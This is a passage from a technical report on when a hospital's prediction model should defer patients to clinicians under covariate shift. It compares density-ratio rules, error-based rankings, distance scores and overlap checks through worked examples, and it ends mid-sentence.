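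They also warn that a classifier that is too simple may not find such a group. In one of their illustrations, a straight boundary cannot separate a dense cluster of test cases from the training data, even though the model may be wrong there. A logistic regression used as a domain classifier could fail in the same way.

In both tests, the new cases were of a kind the model had predicted wrongly or had not been trained on. An older population may also produce a dense group of patients with high ratios, but the model may predict their outcomes well. The ratio alone cannot distinguish such a group from patients with a new disease.

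### The best possible ranking

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask how a model should rank cases to avoid errors. They treat deferral as a test between two hypotheses, that the model's prediction is correct and that it is wrong. The test can result in deferring a correct prediction or keeping a wrong one.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, identifies the best test. Let p_c(x) be the density of characteristics among patients the model gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. The best score is

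s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among rules that defer the same share of correct predictions, the one that keeps the patients with the highest s(x) keeps the fewest wrong predictions. Heng and Soh note that this rule also has the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage. Any score that ranks patients in the same order works equally well.

This score is also a density ratio, but it compares correct cases with incorrect ones, not deployment with training. By Bayes' rule,

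p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [(1 − e(x)) / e(x)] × [E / (1 − E)],

where E is the model's overall error rate in the population. The second factor is the same for every patient, so the best ranking depends only on e(x). The density ratio w(x) does not appear.

For the three age groups in the threshold example, with error rates of 4%, 8% and 20% from youngest to oldest, the scores s(x) at B are about 3.3, 1.6 and 0.5, and the density ratios are 0.4, 1 and 4. Both methods would defer the oldest patients first, because the group that became more common also has the highest error rate. If the error rates of the youngest and oldest groups were swapped, the density-ratio rule would still defer the oldest patients first, even though they would then have the lowest error rate.

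The formula also implies that ranking cases by the model's confidence, meaning its highest predicted probability, is optimal if that probability equals the model's chance of being right. Chow's rule is optimal under the same condition. In practice the condition often fails because neural networks' predicted probabilities tend not to match their accuracy.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) propose using a margin instead. A neural network gives each possible answer a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities, and the margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores. Rescaling all the raw scores, a common way to correct overconfidence, changes the probabilities but not the order in which the margin ranks cases. Heng and Soh prove that with only two outcomes, such as death and survival, the margin ranks patients in the same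 order as the highest probability. Any advantage the margin has in tests with many possible answers would therefore not carry over to a model that makes a yes-or-no prediction.

### Scores based on distance

Distance from the training data can also measure how familiar a case is. Heng and Soh tested two standard out-of-distribution scores based on distance, both computed from the features a neural network extracts from its input. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how the features vary together. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the k-th closest training case.

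Heng and Soh then modified each score to approximate p_c(x)/p_w(x). They split the training cases into those the model classified correctly and those it classified wrongly, and compared a new case's distance to each set. A case receives a high score if it is close to the correctly classified cases and far from the wrongly classified ones.

The modified Mahalanobis score is optimal if the features are normally distributed within each of the two sets. The modified nearest-neighbour score doesn't require normality, but its guarantee holds only as the number of training cases of both kinds grows without limit. A clinical model that makes few errors on a small dataset could be far from that limit.

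Both new scores use outcomes only from the training population. They can still rank patients correctly under covariate shift, because changing the mix of patients only multiplies p_c(x)/p_w(x) by a constant. This requires overlap, since A's records can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong about types of patients A never saw.

Heng and Soh tested the scores on ImageNet photographs and on shifted test sets, each of which combined the original photographs with other images, such as sketches or corrupted images. They define covariate shift more loosely than this report does, as a change in how images look while the possible labels stay the same. They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is an ideal ranking and 1 is the expected result of deferring at random.

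The table shows averages over four test sets for three classifiers. Lower values are better. ResNet50 is a relatively small network trained only on ImageNet. EVA is a much larger image classifier, and CLIP was trained on pairs of images and text.

| Score used to rank cases | ResNet50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.226 | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Margin | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
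| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.284 | 0.619 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.940 | 0.282 | 0.567 |
| Modified Mahalanobis | 0.380 | 0.180 | 0.263 |
| Modified nearest-neighbour | 0.521 | 0.188 | 0.235 |
| Modified Mahalanobis plus margin | 0.195 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| Modified nearest-neighbour plus margin | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.187 |

Distance from the training data was a poor guide to error. For ResNet50, both standard distance scores were barely better than random on average at identifying errors, and the Mahalanobis score was worse than random on sketches. Both scores did better with EVA and CLIP, but the classifier's highest class probability was still a better guide on average. Adjusting the distance scores to account for where the model had been right and wrong improved them for every classifier, but for ResNet50 the adjusted scores alone were still much worse than the highest class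 probability.

The results on text were similar. For a language model tested on Amazon product reviews under shift, the two standard distance scores gave 0.750 and 0.711, compared with 0.401 for the highest probability (lower is better). Combining a modified Mahalanobis distance with the highest probability gave the best result, 0.387.

These experiments are indirect evidence about density-ratio deferral because Heng and Soh did not test w(x), which can be high even for patients who resemble many training cases. They also used images and reviews, not patient records. Still, their results support the basic objection that a model will not necessarily get an unfamiliar case wrong.

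### Density ratios with a different meaning

Two papers use the term "density ratio" for deferral rules that do not compare two hospitals. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) starts with a trained model and a single population. It defines an idealized distribution by changing the mix of cases to favour those on which the model does well, with a penalty for moving too far from the real mix. The model rejects a case when its density in the idealized distribution is low relative to its density in the real one.

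If the penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ratio has the formula

ρ(x) = exp(−L(x)/λ) / Z,

where L(x) is the model's expected loss on cases like x, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the average ratio equal 1. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.1. For the same three age groups, the idealized shares of B's patients are then 36%, 49% and 15%, compared with real shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, which gives ratios of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the model defers patients aged 80 and over.

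This looks like the result of B's original rule, but here the oldest patients have a low ρ(x) because the model is often wrong about them, not because they are more common at B than at A. If the model predicted their outcomes perfectly, ρ(x) would be high and the model would keep them all, while w(x) would still be 4. Soen and colleagues prove that their method reproduces Chow's rule when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

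L(x) is hard to estimate. Soen and colleagues calculate it from the model's calibrated probabilities, so the ratio measures the uncertainty in those probabilities and misses errors made with high confidence.

Soen and colleagues tested the method on gas-sensor readings, human movement data and handwritten digits, sometimes after changing 25% of the training labels at random. Overall, it was competitive with or better than four alternatives, although some of these did better on digits with altered labels. They took the training and test cases from the same datasets, using cross-validation, so the results do not show how well the method would work at another hospital.

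*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* extends the idea to a model that works with an expert. Its rule defers to the expert when the density of the model's idealized distribution is low relative to that of the expert's. The density of the real population cancels out of this ratio. In the version that reproduces Chow's rule, the decision depends only on the difference between the model's expected loss and the expert's, so a difficult case stays with the model if the expert would do no better.

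The four ratios differ in what they compare and in the data they need.

| Source of the rule | What the ratio compares | Deferral when the ratio is | Main data requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio deferral | Deployment with training | High | Characteristics of patients in both populations |
| Heng and Soh | Correct predictions with wrong ones | Low | Cases with known outcomes |
| Soen and colleagues | Idealized population with the real one | Low | Calibrated probabilities |
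| *Density-Ratio Losses* | Model's idealized population with the expert's | Low | Known outcomes and the expert's decisions |

The last three rules rank cases by expected errors, which w(x) does not measure, so their results are not evidence that deferring patients with a high w(x) works.

### Combining unfamiliarity and uncertainty

A hospital can use the density ratio together with the model's confidence, most simply by applying a separate threshold to each. Suppose the density-ratio rule uses τ = 5 and the confidence rule defers patients whose predicted risk of death is between 20% and 80%. Assume the two populations differ only in age, so patients of the same age are otherwise similar at both hospitals.

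| Patient | Density ratio | Predicted risk | Defer if either rule applies | Defer only if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 | 0.6 | 5% | Keep | Keep |
| Aged 60 | 0.6 | 45% | Defer | Keep |
| Aged 88 | 10 | 97% | Defer | Keep |
| Aged 88 | 10 | 45% | Defer | Defer |

Deferring if either rule applies preserves the bound of τ × e_P, because additional deferrals cannot increase the number of wrong predictions among the patients who are kept. It also catches ambiguous patients whom the density ratio would miss. However, it increases the workload, which includes easy cases such as the 88-year-old with a predicted risk of 97%.

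Deferring only when both rules apply reduces the workload, but the bound no longer holds. This approach relies on the model's confidence for patients with a high ratio, for whom A's data may provide the least evidence that the confidence is justified. It also does not defer the ambiguous 60-year-old.

A third option is to combine the two measures into a single score, as Heng and Soh did by adding the margin to their modified distance scores. They found that they could set the weights simply by giving the two parts similar magnitudes. One of these sums had the best average for each of the three image classifiers in the table. The improvement over the margin alone was small for ResNet50, from 0.207 to 0.195, and larger for CLIP, from 0.239 to 0.187. On sketches, ResNet50's highest probability alone beat both sums, with a score of 0.196.

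Which combination worked depended on the amount of data. When Heng and Soh used 1% of the labelled ImageNet training images to compute CLIP's distance scores, the sum with the modified nearest-neighbour score reached 0.229 on the original photographs, still better than the margin's 0.246. The sum with the modified Mahalanobis score worsened to 0.638 because there were too few images to estimate each class's features. A hospital with few recorded errors could face the same problem.

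Combining two measures does not always help. SIRC, a method that Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, multiplies the model's uncertainty by a factor that grows as the features become more unusual. The factor is about 1.05 for a typical case and 2 for one whose familiarity score is three standard deviations below average. In Heng and Soh's tests, SIRC did worse than the highest predicted probability alone on all three models, scoring 0.718 for ResNet50, 0.295 for EVA and 0.913 for CLIP. Heng and Soh note that such methods are usually designed to detect cases from new classes, which is a different problem from covariate shift.

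A weighted sum that included w(x) would also lose the τ bound, because a confident enough prediction could outweigh any density ratio. B could keep the bound by deferring every patient with a ratio above τ and using the combined score only for those below it.

Hospital A's records can help show whether w(x) improves error prediction beyond the model's confidence alone. Using patients whose data were not used to train the model, A could fit a logistic regression with confidence and w(x) as inputs and whether the model was wrong as the outcome. If including w(x) improved the predictions, the regression would give an estimate of e(x), which the best ranking requires. Under covariate shift, that estimate would also apply at B.

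The test would be weakest for patients with high ratios, who are the most important ones for the deferral rule. In the age example, only about 87 of 5,000 patients at A would have a ratio above 5. If the model were wrong for 2% of them, A would expect one or two errors, too few to reliably distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 5%.

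## Where does density-ratio estimation break down?

The deferral rule depends most on the density ratio for the patients whom Hospital B's rule should defer. The ratio is also hardest to estimate for these patients, because Hospital A's training data contain relatively few patients like them.

Suppose B compares 1,000 of its own records with 1,000 training records from A, and 20 of B's records come from patients with a particular condition. The estimated ratio is 20 divided by the number of records with that condition in A's sample, so with τ = 5 the rule defers the group if that number is three or fewer. The table shows how often chance alone would lead the rule to keep a group it should defer, assuming the group's true share of B's patients is 2%.

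| True ratio | Expected number in A's sample | Chance of wrongly keeping the group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 2 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.2 | Less than 0.01% |

When the true ratio is 100, the estimate is almost useless as a measure of its size. A's sample usually contains no such patient, which leaves the ratio undefined, and a single one would bring the estimate down to 20. The rule defers the group in both cases, because it depends only on which side of τ the ratio is on. Estimation errors weaken the rule's protection only when they move a ratio from above τ to below it. If the rule keeps some patients whose true ratio is as high as 1.5τ, the bound on wrong predictions among kept patients rises from τ × e_P to 1.5τ × e_P. Overestimates take up clinicians' time but don't affect the bound.

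This only partly resolves the difficulty. B knew in advance which group to count, but a domain classifier has to find such groups itself. The classifier estimates the ratio for rare kinds of patients partly from similar, more common ones, so if it is too simple it can miss a small group, as Goldwasser and colleagues warn, however many records it learns from.

A deferral rule compares the density ratio itself with τ, so an estimation error can change who is deferred even when it lies in a direction that does not affect the model's prediction score. Such errors can do little harm in other uses of the ratio. In a simulation with five covariates, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found that one estimate differed from the true ratio by 0.69 on average over the training population, where the true ratio averages 1. On the scale of the prediction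 score, the discrepancy was only 0.003, because most of the error lay in directions that did not affect the score.

### Missing overlap and thin overlap

Where the two populations don't overlap, no finite density ratio exists, however many records the hospitals collect. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) illustrates this with two uniform distributions that share only the interval from 0 to 1. The rule should defer every patient outside the shared range, but B may not be able to identify them. A type of patient who makes up 0.02% of A's population will be absent from 82% of samples of 1,000, so a type missing from the sample could be either absent from A's population or just rare.

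Overlap is thin when every kind of patient at B also occurs at A, but some are so rare at A that the ratio has no upper limit. The same paper gives the example of two normal distributions, one with mean −10 and standard deviation 2, the other with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. If the first is the training population, the ratio at 10 is about 2 × 10²¹, and no realistic training set would include anyone near that value. Measurements with a limited range can have the same problem, as in the paper's example of two distributions between 0 and 1 whose ratio grows without limit near 1.

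Statistical guarantees often require strict overlap, which puts both an upper and a lower limit on the ratio. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that if a covariate is normally distributed in both populations, strict overlap holds only if the two distributions are identical. The earlier example with mean ages of 60 and 70 therefore fails the condition. Deferral can still be practical when the ratio is unbounded, since a rule with τ = 5 defers only 13% of B's patients in that example.

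Thin overlap does more damage to reweighting, and the effective sample size measures how much. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that in large samples the effective sample size, as a share of the actual one, approaches

1 / E_P[w(x)²].

In the age example, the mean squared ratio is e, or about 2.7, so 10,000 training records are worth about 3,700.

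The mean squared ratio can also be infinite, as it is for a normally distributed measurement whose standard deviation at B is at least 1.41 times that at A, even when the means are equal. The effective sample size then shrinks towards zero as a share of A's records as A adds more. A deferral rule can handle this. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 at A and 1.5 at B, a rule with τ = 5 defers the 7% of B's patients with the most extreme values in either direction.

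### Populations that are too easy to separate

A ratio can also be impossible to estimate from a realistic sample even though it exists and the domain classifier has the right mathematical form. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, show how with one covariate that has a standard deviation of 1 in both populations. If its mean is −m in training and m in deployment, then

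w(x) = exp(2mx),

and a logistic regression with a slope of 2m gives the ratio exactly.

Suppose m is 4 and each hospital supplies 10,000 records. On average, only 0.3 records per hospital fall on the other hospital's side of zero, and in more than half of such samples none do. When none do, a steeper slope always improves the logistic regression's fit, so the estimated slope grows without limit instead of settling at the correct value of 8. Choi and colleagues show that the number of records needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m².

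In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call a gap like this a density chasm. In one experiment, they estimated the ratio between the densities of two normal distributions with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. Their classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search, so neither a poor model nor a failed search could explain an error. Even with 10,000 draws from each distribution, the estimate was far from the truth. Over the range of sample sizes they tested, the number of draws had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

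Density-ratio estimation can break down because a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate without getting the ratio right. With equal numbers of records from each hospital, a predicted deployment probability of s = 0.999 gives a ratio of about 1,000, while s = 0.99999 gives about 100,000. Both values assign the record to deployment with near certainty, so the data provide little evidence for choosing between them.

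Rhodes and colleagues report that estimation usually works when the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the populations is below about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This is a rough guide rather than a safe limit, because the standard formula gives only about 13 nats for their own one-parameter example.

A density chasm may matter less for deferral than these results suggest. With m = 4, the true ratio passes 5 at x = 0.2, and nearly all of B's patients are above that value. A classifier whose slope is far too steep would defer almost the same patients. Its estimated ratios would be useless as weights, but the rule would correctly defer nearly everyone at B, so A's model would be of little use there.

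### Many small shifts

Large ratios can also build up from modest differences. Suppose a record has ten independent covariates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each with a mean of 0 at A and 1 at B. The ratio is the product of ten separate ratios:

w(x) = exp(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 5).

Each covariate multiplies the mean squared ratio by e, so with ten covariates it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table shows the deterioration as the number of covariates grows. None of this deterioration comes from estimation error, because the table uses the true ratio throughout.

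| Number of covariates | Mean squared ratio | Effective size of 10,000 training records | Share of B's patients deferred at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 13% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1,400 | 33% |
| 5 | 148 | 67 | 65% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 86% |

The effective sample size can fall below 1 because the table uses the whole population's mean squared ratio. The formula for an actual sample never gives less than 1 and would usually give a much more reassuring figure, because a sample of 10,000 is unlikely to include the few patients with the largest ratios.

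The divergence between these populations is only 5 nats, and 40 such covariates would be needed to reach 20 nats. A logistic regression with 11 coefficients has the right form to estimate the ratio. The difficulty is with the deferral rule, since even the random rule, which defers as few patients as possible while preserving the bound of 5 × e_P, would have to defer 77% of B's patients.

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding covariates cannot raise the population's effective sample size. The ratio for age alone, for example, is the average of the full ratios among A's patients of that age, and averaging cannot increase a mean square. They also bound how far the error at B can exceed the weighted error at A. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so going from one covariate to ten in this example makes it about 90 times looser.

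D'Amour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for studies that compare treated and untreated patients, where the mathematics is the same. Suppose the two groups are of equal size and a classifier's probability of membership, if correct, always lies between 10% and 90%. The density ratio is then between 1/9 and 9, and their formula limits the divergence to about 1.8 nats, however many covariates there are. With 100 uncorrelated, standardized covariates, the two groups' means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations per covariate on average.

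These limits are less severe when covariates are strongly correlated. Heart rate, blood pressure and lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) may all change with illness severity, so ten such measurements can add much less to the ratio than ten independent ones. The ten-covariate example therefore probably overstates the problem for a real record with ten such measurements. But real records may contain hundreds of variables, so the example does not overstate the problem for every record.

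Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation*, show the problem in single-cell data. They had 48 control profiles to represent target groups measured on 500 covariates. Standard weighting methods put most of the weight on a few controls, yet barely reduced the difference between the groups. With so few controls, weights that match the target more closely also tend to be more concentrated, which makes the result noisier.

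### Leaving out covariates that do not affect the error

The number of deferrals falls sharply if the model's error rate depends on only one covariate. Let w₁(x₁) be the density ratio for that covariate alone, and defer patients for whom it exceeds τ. The share of B's patients whom the model keeps and gets wrong is then

Σ q(x)e(x₁) = Σ q₁(x₁)e(x₁) ≤ τ Σ p₁(x₁)e(x₁) ≤ τ × e_P,

where the first three sums cover only the patients whom the rule keeps. The other nine covariates disappear because they do not change the error rate. In the ten-covariate example, B would defer 13% of its patients instead of 86% and have the same bound. The effective sample size would rise from below one to about 3,700.

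The calculation requires only that patients with the same value of x₁ have the same average error rate at both hospitals. The model can still use all ten covariates, which need not be independent.

In the Mandoline paper, Chen and colleagues give an example where an irrelevant covariate makes the full density ratio useless. The covariate lies between 0 and 1 for all training cases and between −1 and 0 for all deployment cases, so the two populations do not overlap. Every training case therefore receives a weight of zero, and the estimated deployment error rate is zero whatever the model does. A deferral rule based on the same ratio would defer everyone. Removing the irrelevant covariate solves both problems.

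Removing a covariate that does affect the error is dangerous. Suppose 10% of A's patients and 40% of B's are frail, and the two hospitals have the same mix of ages. The model is wrong for 30% of frail patients and 5% of others, regardless of age. Its error rate is 7.5% at A and 15% at B. A density ratio based on age alone is 1 for everyone, so the rule defers no one and predicts that B's error rate will also be 7.5%.

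Data from A's held-out patients can be used to check whether the error rate varies with frailty. But if few of these patients are frail, it is hard both to estimate the density ratio and to decide which covariates to leave out.

### Codes, units and missing values

Health records contain many variables that differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the patients. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) note in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that two hospitals may use different LOINC codes (laboratory test identifiers) for clinically equivalent tests. Hospitals may also report results in different units. Lasko and colleagues explain that an algorithm can easily infer which hospital produced a record in a multi-site dataset, and that even an X-ray's pixels can reveal its origin.

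A domain classifier's only task is to tell the two hospitals apart, so it will use any clue that does so. Suppose a laboratory code appears in 99% of B's records and 1% of A's, regardless of the kind of patient. The ratio is multiplied by 99 when the code is present and divided by 99 when it is absent. In the age example, the code raises a 40-year-old's ratio from 0.08 to about 8, so a rule with τ = 5 defers a patient of a familiar age. Without the code, an 88-year-old's ratio falls from 10 to about 0.1, so the rule keeps them. The code therefore causes unnecessary deferrals and makes the rule miss some of the patients that B wanted to find.

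Whether the domain classifier should see such a variable depends on how the prediction model uses it. If A records creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and B in micromoles per litre, a normal result is about 1 at A and 88 at B. If B gives the model its raw numbers, the predictions may be badly wrong, and B is right to defer everyone until the units are fixed. If B converts the numbers for the model but not for the domain classifier, it will defer everyone unnecessarily.

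Missing values are harder to handle because they depend on both the patient's condition and the hospital's testing practices. Clinicians often order a test because they suspect an abnormal result, so a missing result also carries information about the patient. Suppose low-risk patients are equally common at both hospitals, but A measures lactate in 5% of them and B in all of them. A low-risk patient with a recorded normal lactate then has a density ratio of 20 solely because the hospitals test at different rates.

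The same difference in ordering can also cause concept shift, which the ratio cannot detect. A recorded lactate may mean that a doctor at A was worried about the patient, whereas at B it means only that the patient was admitted. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that recorded data may not be enough to tell whether this has happened. It constructs two models that fit the same data exactly. Moving a patient with a given true condition between the sites has no effect on the patient's risk in the first model but changes it by 9.6 percentage points in the second.

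Insurance claims data suggest that recording habits can be much easier to detect than differences between patients. *Nesting or resolution?* (2026) grouped patients by patterns of billing markers in data without hospital identifiers. The patterns explained 65% of the variation in whether a patient had any laboratory value on record, but only 12% in a standard score of long-term illness and 4% in sex.

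The patterns only partly matched the actual hospitals. Within individual periods, agreement was between 0.11 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures may understate how well a domain classifier would do, because sorting patients into many hospitals is harder than distinguishing A from B.

Lasko and colleagues warn that removing site-dependent information from a prediction model is likely to make its predictions worse, because that information can help predict the outcome. B can avoid this by removing the site-dependent variables only from the domain classifier, but the deferral rule then offers no protection against errors that depend on those variables.

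### Repeated measurements

Many hospital models use a series of measurements taken during a patient's stay, and the ratio for a whole series can become extreme even if each reading differs little between hospitals. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey this problem across several sciences. If each reading depends only on the one before it, the ratio for a series is the ratio for the first reading multiplied by a further ratio for each later step. When the step ratios are independent and have the same distribution, the mean squared ratio for T steps is

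(E_P[r²])ᵀ,

where r is the ratio for one step.

Suppose the mean squared ratio for one hourly reading is 1.1, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations in a normally distributed measurement. Then 10,000 stays at A have an effective sample size of about 1,000 after 24 readings, 100 after 48 and one after 96, even though a shift this small might not concern anyone looking at a single reading.

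The multiplication is less severe if the two hospitals differ mainly in which patients they admit. If B's patients arrive with higher blood pressure but it then changes in the same way as at A, the first reading accounts for the whole ratio. The ratio keeps growing with each reading when the hospitals differ at every step, for instance because B measures patients more often or adjusts their drugs differently.

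A single step can also remove overlap. If B uses a treatment that A never had, no finite ratio exists for any stay that includes it. Stays without the treatment can still have finite ratios, so the survey's claim that one such gap makes the two sets of trajectories mutually singular, meaning they have no overlap at all, is too strong.

B could limit the multiplication by calculating the ratio from a short window, such as the last six hours, or from summaries, such as the highest heart rate so far. According to the survey, a fixed window keeps only short-range patterns, so the ratio could miss an unfamiliar course of illness that develops over several days.

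### Remedies that keep the full ratio

Limiting the size of the ratio makes it more stable. With the relative density ratio described earlier and α = 0.1, ratios of 50 and 5,000 become 8.5 and 10. This doesn't affect deferral, because the rule would defer both groups of patients either way. The rule still has to distinguish a ratio of 4 from one of 6, which become 3.1 and 4.

Such a limit harms reweighting more. If B caps the ratios at 20 in the ten-covariate example, the weights average 0.38 instead of 1, and the patients who are rarest at A remain under-represented. B's estimate would be more stable, but it would describe a population that differs from B's own.

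A different estimator may help. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that domain classifiers can produce highly variable weights when overlap is limited, and uses kernel mean matching instead. However, standard kernel mean matching cannot score new patients, so B would have to extend it before using it for deferral.

Rhodes and colleagues propose telescoping as a remedy for density chasms. It replaces one difficult ratio with several easier ones by creating a chain of intermediate datasets between the two populations, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. A ratio of 10,000, for example, could be the product of four ratios of 10. In the one-parameter experiment, telescoping was more accurate with 100 draws than the ordinary method with 100,000. In another test, with 320 covariates, it remained accurate at a divergence of 80 nats.

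The method requires a hospital to choose and fit several ratios instead of one, and errors can accumulate. If each of four estimates is 20% too low, their product is 59% too low. The hospital also fits each ratio to different intermediate data but must apply all of them to the same patient. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, but they say it needs further study. They tested simulated data and images of characters, not health records. An intermediate dataset built from health records would contain artificial patients, each with a mix of values from two real ones.

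Choi and colleagues instead transform the data before estimating the ratio. They train a normalizing flow, a neural network whose transformation can be reversed, on records from both populations together. The flow moves the two groups closer together, so the classifier compares less widely separated groups. The true ratio for each record stays the same because the transformation is reversible. In their example with two covariates, a flow trained in advance gave the most accurate ratios, while one trained only to separate the groups gave poor ones.

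This approach requires a second complex model that must also fit the data well. Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) use flows differently in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, calculating the ratio along a path from each record to random noise. Their derivation assumes that the two populations cover the same range of values, so a more flexible estimator still needs overlap.

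Telescoping and reversible features are both meant to estimate the full ratio more accurately. In the ten-covariate example, B would still defer 86% of its patients even with a perfect estimate.

### Subgroups chosen by clinicians

Reducing that share requires a ratio based on less information. Mandoline lets users choose the information by writing yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether a patient is on dialysis. It then estimates how much more common each combination of answers is in deployment. Users can also specify how accurate they think each question is and which ones are related, and the method adjusts the ratio accordingly.

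Chen and colleagues tested how well Mandoline estimates a model's accuracy on new text and images. Its estimation error was up to three times smaller than standard importance weighting's when the questions fully captured the shift, and up to two times smaller when they were noisy and missed part of a large shift. These results support using subgroups to estimate performance, but the experiments did not cover deferral or health records.

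B's main advantage is that clinicians can leave out laboratory codes and other features that identify the hospital. Its main drawback is that the ratio covers only differences that someone thought to ask about. No question would cover a disease that nobody anticipated, so the rule might keep patients who have it instead of deferring them.

The choice of age cut-off can also change the decision for a large group. In the age example, patients aged 75 and over are 4.6 times as common at B as at A, so a rule with τ = 5 defers none of them, including a 95-year-old whose own ratio is 20. With a cut-off of 80, the ratio is 7.0 and the rule defers everyone aged 80 and over, including 80-year-olds whose own ratio is 4.5.

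### Checking the overlap

B can check for poor overlap before relying on any of these methods. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which studies deaths from severe sepsis, describes a check proposed by King and Zeng. It tests whether each patient in one group lies inside the convex hull of the other, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of that group's records. The model has to extrapolate for any patient outside A's hull.

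This check needs no density ratio, but with a moderate or large number of covariates it may flag most of B's patients. It can also miss a gap in A's data. If A's patients are all under 40 or over 70, a 55-year-old lies inside the hull even though A treated nobody of that age.

The domain classifier's accuracy provides another check. D'Amour and colleagues prove that when a classifier can separate two groups well, only a small share of patients can have a moderate ratio. The same reasoning gives a limit for deferral. If B tests its classifier on new records, with equal numbers from each hospital, and τ is at least 1, then a rule that uses the true ratio for the same covariates has

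coverage ≤ 2τ × (1 − accuracy).

With τ = 5 and an accuracy of 99%, the model can keep at most 10% of B's patients. The limit is often loose, so a high limit doesn't guarantee that the model will keep many patients. In the ten-covariate example, the best possible accuracy is 94%, which gives a limit of 57%, but the true coverage is 14%.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest that when overlap is poor, analysts should consider changing the covariates instead of discarding more patients. B can find which covariates to change by refitting the classifier without one group of variables at a time. If accuracy falls from 99% to 70% without the laboratory codes, the codes accounted for most of the apparent difference between the hospitals. B can leave them out of the ratio if the prediction model's errors do not depend on them.

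## What can be guaranteed about the patients the model keeps?

The bound of τ × e_P on wrong predictions among kept patients assumes that Hospital B knows every density ratio exactly. Some methods can limit errors without known or estimated ratios, using only A's records with outcomes and B's records without them, but their theoretical guarantees require strong assumptions about the outcomes. Methods that weight A's patients by their density ratios avoid those assumptions, but their guarantees weaken when the ratios are estimated.

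### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after the two populations. An algorithm receives records with outcomes from P and records without outcomes from Q. It returns a prediction model and a selector, which decides whom the model keeps. For a chosen level ε, two conditions must hold with high probability:

- The model keeps and misclassifies at most a share ε of all deployment patients.
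- The selector rejects at most a share ε of training patients.

The second condition stops the selector from meeting the first by deferring everyone. It also limits the workload at B, because the share of B's patients in any group is at most k times the share of A's, plus the excess mass D_k. In the earlier example with mean ages of 60 and 70, D_5 is 4.6%. A selector that rejects 1% of A's patients therefore rejects at most 5 × 1% + 4.6% = 9.6% of B's.

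According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm keeps the sum of the two shares below roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of records from each hospital and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate models are. A linear classifier with eight predictors has a VC dimension of 9, so for that classifier √(d/n) is 3% with 10,000 records from each hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, so halving the guaranteed level takes about four times as many records.

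### The min-max method

Kalai and Kanade, who wrote *Towards optimally abstaining*, instead give each deferral a fixed cost c and each error a cost of 1. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a model to A's records.
2. Consider every classifier in a chosen class that gives the correct outcome for all of A's training patients.
3. For each possible choice of whom to defer at B, calculate the total cost if the least favourable of these classifiers were the truth.
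4. Choose the deferrals with the lowest worst-case cost.

Suppose a disease affects everyone above a certain age and nobody below it, but that age is unknown. A's oldest patient without the disease is 70 and its youngest with the disease is 78, so the model uses a cut-off of 74. B has 100 patients, including six aged 71 to 73 and ten aged 75 to 77. If the model keeps everyone, it could be wrong about all ten patients aged 75 to 77. If c is 0.15, deferring all 16 removes any chance of error and gives a total loss of 2.4, the lowest worst-case loss possible.

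The method would keep a 90-year-old, because every possible cut-off gives the same prediction at that age. With the ratios from the earlier age example, a density-ratio rule with τ = 5 would instead defer the 90-year-old (ratio 12) and keep the 16 patients whose outcomes are in doubt (ratios between 1.8 and 3.3).

A simpler approach is to defer every patient about whom the possible classifiers disagree. This gives the same answer here, but Kalai and Kanade warn that it can defer everyone even when the two populations are identical. When patients have many recorded characteristics, some classifier that fits A's records may disagree with the model about almost any individual. The min-max method avoids this problem because it counts the errors that one classifier could reveal at once, and a single classifier is unlikely to fit all of A's records and still disagree with the model about many similar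 patients.

Their theorem states that the expected cost per patient at B is at most

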